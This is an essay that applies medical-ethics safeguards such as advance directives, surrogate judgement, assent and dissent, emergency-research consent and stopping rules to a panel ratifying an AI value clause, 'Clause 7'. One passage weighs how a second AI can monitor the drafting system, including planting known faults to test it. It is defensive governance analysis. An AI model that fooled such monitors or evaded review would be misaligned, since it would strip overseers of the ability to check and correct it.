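An advance directive is an instruction a person gives while she can make her own decisions, for a time when she can't. She can name a surrogate or settle particular questions, for instance by refusing life support if she will never wake up. The nearest equivalent for an AI system's values is the set of plain limits on Clause 7, such as the ban on using it to justify killing anyone, if people set those limits while they still run their own affairs.

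Advance directives often don't fit the situation that arises. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, concluded that no legal document can replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot", once the actual dilemma is clear. Limits set on an AI in advance can have the same problem, since a limit that protects food supplies does not help a town that loses its water.

A directive can also conflict with what a person later wants. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. She develops it, stops caring about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should govern, because she could run her life by her own convictions only before the dementia. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that a patient who still values things, such as her family, keeps her authority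 even if she needs help to act on her values. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honouring only a person's current desires.

A similar conflict could arise between the people who ratify a specification and those who later live under it, but it is easier to settle. Dworkin's case for deferring to the earlier self depends on her having greater capacity than the later one. People in 2100 will probably be no less capable than the twelve, and they will have seen the clause in use for decades. So the twelve may leave instructions for the AI system, but later panels should be able to change them.

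### Surrogates

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided if she had been able to decide in her present circumstances, and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humankind would want has much the same structure, with a machine as the surrogate.

Surrogates are rather bad at predicting which treatment a patient would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for imagined emergencies and their surrogates independently predicted the choices. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand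 didn't help.

A crude rule predicted patients' treatment choices as accurately as their surrogates did. It assumed that any patient would want life-saving treatment that offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent.

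Such figures can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered imagined strokes. Surrogates predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether patients would choose a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. When the choice was between the drug and a randomised trial, surrogates identified only 9 of the 43 patients who wanted the trial. An AI system that predicts people's considered values could likewise score well on questions about cruelty and theft, where nearly everybody agrees, and still predict poorly how much weight they would give to a person living in the year 2500.

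Surrogates may also rely on their own wishes when predicting a patient's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they did. Couples often agree, so that expectation isn't necessarily wrong.

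The drafter of Clause 7 would be a much worse surrogate, because it would be predicting people's considered opinion of its own work. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, revised 2024) avoids this arrangement in medical research by requiring a researcher who wants to enrol someone incapable of consent to seek consent from that person's legally authorised representative. For the same reason, the reviewers' surrogate should be neither the drafter nor a copy of it.

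Substituted judgement also depends on how the person has judged similar matters in the past. A surrogate can reconstruct the choice of a woman who made medical decisions for forty years, but nobody has ever been able to judge Clause 7. In the usual order, the surrogate would turn next to the best interests standard. Jaworska's encyclopedia entry describes a case in between, a child who can't weigh the complex consequences of two treatments but loves dancing, which one of the treatments might end. A good surrogate would start from the child's love of dancing. The reviewers similarly have views about their grandchildren, fairness and promises to the dead, and a surrogate could ask which rule serves those views best. She would then be judging what is good for them by their own values rather than reporting a decision they had made.

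Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, criticises a proposal for an AI surrogate, a language model trained on a patient's emails, posts and other digital traces to predict her choice. If those traces show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them. If they don't, the model relies on patterns in the wider population and may express its guess in her style, so that nobody can tell the guess from evidence. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds what the patient wrote, with the date and context, and leaves the patient's family to weigh it.

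*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* takes the other side, pointing out that human surrogates are often inaccurate and that many find the task very stressful. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported some kind of prediction tool. They also thought surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

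For Clause 7, the search tool seems the better model. An AI system independent of the drafter could collect people's statements about pensions, climate change and nuclear waste and show them to the panel verbatim. The twelve would learn something about what people think the living owe to their descendants, but less about the clause itself, and the search would find nothing written by the people of 2500.

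### Assent and dissent

Young children can't give valid consent to research, but researchers often ask for their agreement anyway. The *Definitions* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations' rules on research with children distinguishes a child's assent from a parent's permission. Assent must be an affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented.

Twelve yes votes on Clause 7 would be assent. By the standards of paediatric research, they would not authorise anything on their own, because nobody fills the role of the parent, who understands the clause and has a duty to look after the people it affects. If the developer can report only that nobody objected, it doesn't even have assent.

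A person's refusal can be binding even if they lack the understanding needed to consent. For example, if a woman with dementia is in a study and keeps pulling her arm away when a researcher tries to take a blood sample, the researcher should stop, even if her daughter has agreed to the sample on her behalf. The World Medical Association holds that researchers should respect the dissent of a person who can't consent but can express a view about taking part.

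Dissent has less force when the intervention is for the person's own good. Parents can have a four-year-old vaccinated even if he screams. American rules also let an ethics committee approve a study without a child's assent if it offers an important benefit that the child can't get elsewhere. The reviewers' refusal of Clause 7 should count like a research subject's, even if a developer argues that the clause is good for them. Nobody independent has confirmed that it is, as a doctor can for a vaccine, and much of any benefit would go to other people.

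The developer must also decide how many objections block a clause. Suppose each of twelve reviewers independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound clause and a 40 per cent chance of objecting to a faulty one. If one objection is enough, the panel blocks a sound clause 72 per cent of the time. If blocking takes four objections, so that approval requires nine yes votes, the panel blocks a sound clause about 3 per cent of the time and a faulty one about 77 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is optimistic for a clause that the reviewers can't understand. They would object to faulty clauses more often than to sound ones only if someone who could find the faults had warned them.

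### Research in an emergency

A person whose heart has stopped can't consent to a trial of a new way to restart it, and the trial can't wait for her family. The FDA, the American drug regulator, created what it called a narrow exception for such research in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). An ethics committee must find that a study meets all the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

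| Condition for a study without prior consent | Counterpart for Clause 7 |
|---|---|
| Subjects' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | The developer shows that its plain interim rule is dangerous |
| Subjects can't consent, there is no time to reach a representative, and nobody can identify the subjects beforehand | None, because the reviewers have time and lack understanding |
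| Animal and other earlier studies suggest that the subjects themselves may benefit | Simulations and small trials, which show little about distant effects |
| Researchers consult the communities involved | Public discussion of the clause's aims and limits |
| Researchers publish the plan, its risks and its expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards | Easy, except for results centuries away |
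| An independent committee monitors the data | Possible for early effects |
| Researchers try to reach the family, who may object, and later tell the patient, who may leave | Later panels can repeal the clause |

The rule's premise that there is no time to get consent is the part that fits Clause 7 least. Emergency researchers skip consent because waiting would kill the patient, but a developer with a usable interim rule can wait.

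The public safeguards transfer better. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) describes consultation as a two-way discussion held before the ethics committee decides, whereas disclosure only gives the public information. Under the guidance, telling elected officials is not enough, and researchers should include people who have the condition or are at risk of it. It adds that consultation is not "community consent", since a community can't consent on behalf of its members. Even so, Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that through consultation and disclosure, "in essence the community 'consents'". A developer could easily make the same claim about its panel of twelve.

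The American rule also makes it harder for a sponsor to seek out a more lenient committee. If an ethics committee finds that it can't approve an emergency study, it must give its findings in writing. The sponsor must then promptly send them to the FDA and to any other committee that reviews the same study or a substantially equivalent one. Under a similar rule, a developer that took Clause 7 to a second panel would have to give that panel the first panel's objections.

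The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on people who can't consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or carries no more than minimal risk and burden. Clause 7 counts each person in the year 2500 as a fraction of a living person. Those people can't consent to the clause, and it isn't meant to benefit them. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out Clause 7, along with many government budgets, which leave debts to people not yet born. It would be more workable to appoint someone whose only job is to argue for future people in front of the panel.

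### Committees, monitors and stopping rules

Medical research has independent review even when the subjects can consent. Under the Declaration, an ethics committee must have the authority to resist undue influence from the researcher and sponsor, sufficient resources, suitably qualified members and at least one member of the general public. It can also suspend a study already running. In many large trials, a separate data monitoring committee looks at the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment proves harmful or clearly better.

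Trial planners usually fix the stopping rules in advance, partly because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a committee checks the data on a worthless drug five times at equal intervals, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of suggesting an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Planners therefore use stricter thresholds, particularly for early checks. Fixing the rules in advance also stops an enthusiastic researcher from explaining away bad results.

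An ethics committee works because its members can understand a trial plan. For Clause 7, the only reviewer able to follow the drafter's reasons might be another AI system. If the developer chooses and trains that system and can replace it after an unwelcome report, it is no more independent than a committee of the developer's employees. If it answers to the twelve, they have to judge whether it is doing its job, which is the same problem they had with the drafter.

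The panel could partly test the second system by planting faults that people understand and checking whether it reports them. The panel could also let that system object but not approve, because a mistaken objection would cause a delay, whereas a mistaken approval could put a bad rule into effect. Neither measure helps if both systems learned the same error from similar training data.

Some stopping rules don't require anybody to understand the clause. Suppose that every year the drafter publishes twenty forecasts on which Clause 7 relies, each with a range that it is 90 per cent sure contains the true value. If its ranges are accurate, two forecasts will miss on average. The committee suspends the clause if six or more miss. A drafter with accurate ranges would trigger the rule about 1 per cent of the time, and one whose ranges were right only 60 per cent of the time would trigger it about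 87 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent misses, but one drought can make several harvest forecasts miss. The rule would catch bad forecasting but not bad values, and forecasts for 2500 can't be checked in time to trigger it.

### A staged procedure for the twelve

The developer could combine these safeguards, although nobody has tried the combination on a value specification. It would first give the reviewers the prediction test for every clause. They would vote as usual on the clauses whose effects they could predict, such as those on honesty and privacy, and those clauses would override Clause 7 in any conflict.

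The panel would then hire its own explainers for Clause 7. They would have full access to the drafter's records and be paid the same fee whatever they reported. After hearing them, any four reviewers could keep the clause out without giving reasons, and the plain interim rule would apply. If fewer than four objected, the developer could proceed to a trial but would be responsible for it. Under the Declaration, researchers likewise remain responsible for protecting participants who have consented.

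In the first year, the system would act on the interim rule and only record what Clause 7 would have recommended. The explainers would study the cases where the two differed. The system would then apply the clause to small decisions that people could reverse within a few years, and later perhaps to larger ones. It would not apply the clause to anything irreversible, such as letting a species die out.

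Each stage would lapse unless a new panel renewed it. Similarly, researchers must ask emergency patients who recover whether they want to stay in the study. Kumar argues that a single round of information and agreement is too simple a model, because respecting people over whom one has power means leaving them room for recourse, for changes of mind and for things they couldn't have foreseen.

| Part | What it protects against | Where it fails |
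|---|---|---|
| Separate approval of the clauses reviewers understand | An obscure clause passing because the rest of the draft is good | Reviewers may predict simple cases and miss how clauses interact |
| Independent explainers | Flattering summaries and faults that an expert can find | They can't explain what no human can follow |
| Veto on Clause 7 | Pressure to accept a rule that reviewers distrust | It misses faults that nobody notices and may block a good rule |
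| Staged, reversible adoption | Large early mistakes | Harm may appear only after centuries, or only when the system has more power |
| Renewed consent | A mistaken first vote and changed circumstances | Panels may renew out of habit or because they depend on the system |

The stages also share a weakness. Clause 7 matters least in small, reversible decisions, so people could infer little from ten good years of flood defences about what it would do with the whole economy. Eventually they would either limit the clause to small matters permanently or extend it to larger ones on evidence that doesn't quite cover them. Limiting it seems the better default, unless the interim rule is doing serious damage.

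### Whether the safeguards insult the reviewers

A reviewer could fairly resent these safeguards, since she is a capable adult and the developer is borrowing rules from the care of infants and comatose patients. Adults sign mortgages they don't fully understand and vote for governments whose budgets they have never read. Excluding people on the grounds that they wouldn't understand also has an ugly history, which includes the literacy tests that kept many black Americans from voting.

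The main reply is that a person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Pope (2023), in lecture slides on advance directives, gives the example of a patient who can't make a complex medical decision but can choose her dinner and appoint an agent. He also distinguishes substitute decision-making from supported decision-making, in which other people help the patient understand but she still makes the decision. Most of the staged procedure is supported decision-making. The reviewers decide on the clauses they understand, hire the explainers and hold the veto, and nobody can vote yes on their behalf.

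Literacy tests took power from one group and left it with another, whereas this procedure restricts the developer's staff, who can't follow Clause 7 either, more than it restricts the reviewers. It would arguably be less respectful to have the reviewers sign a rule that nobody could explain to them and call that their choice.

The worry about exclusion remains serious if the developer decides which clauses are too hard, because it could say this of any clause it expected reviewers to reject. The reviewers should decide instead, after seeing their scores on the prediction test. Some might still want to accept Clause 7 outright, as some patients accept an experimental drug, but other people would also bear the risk.
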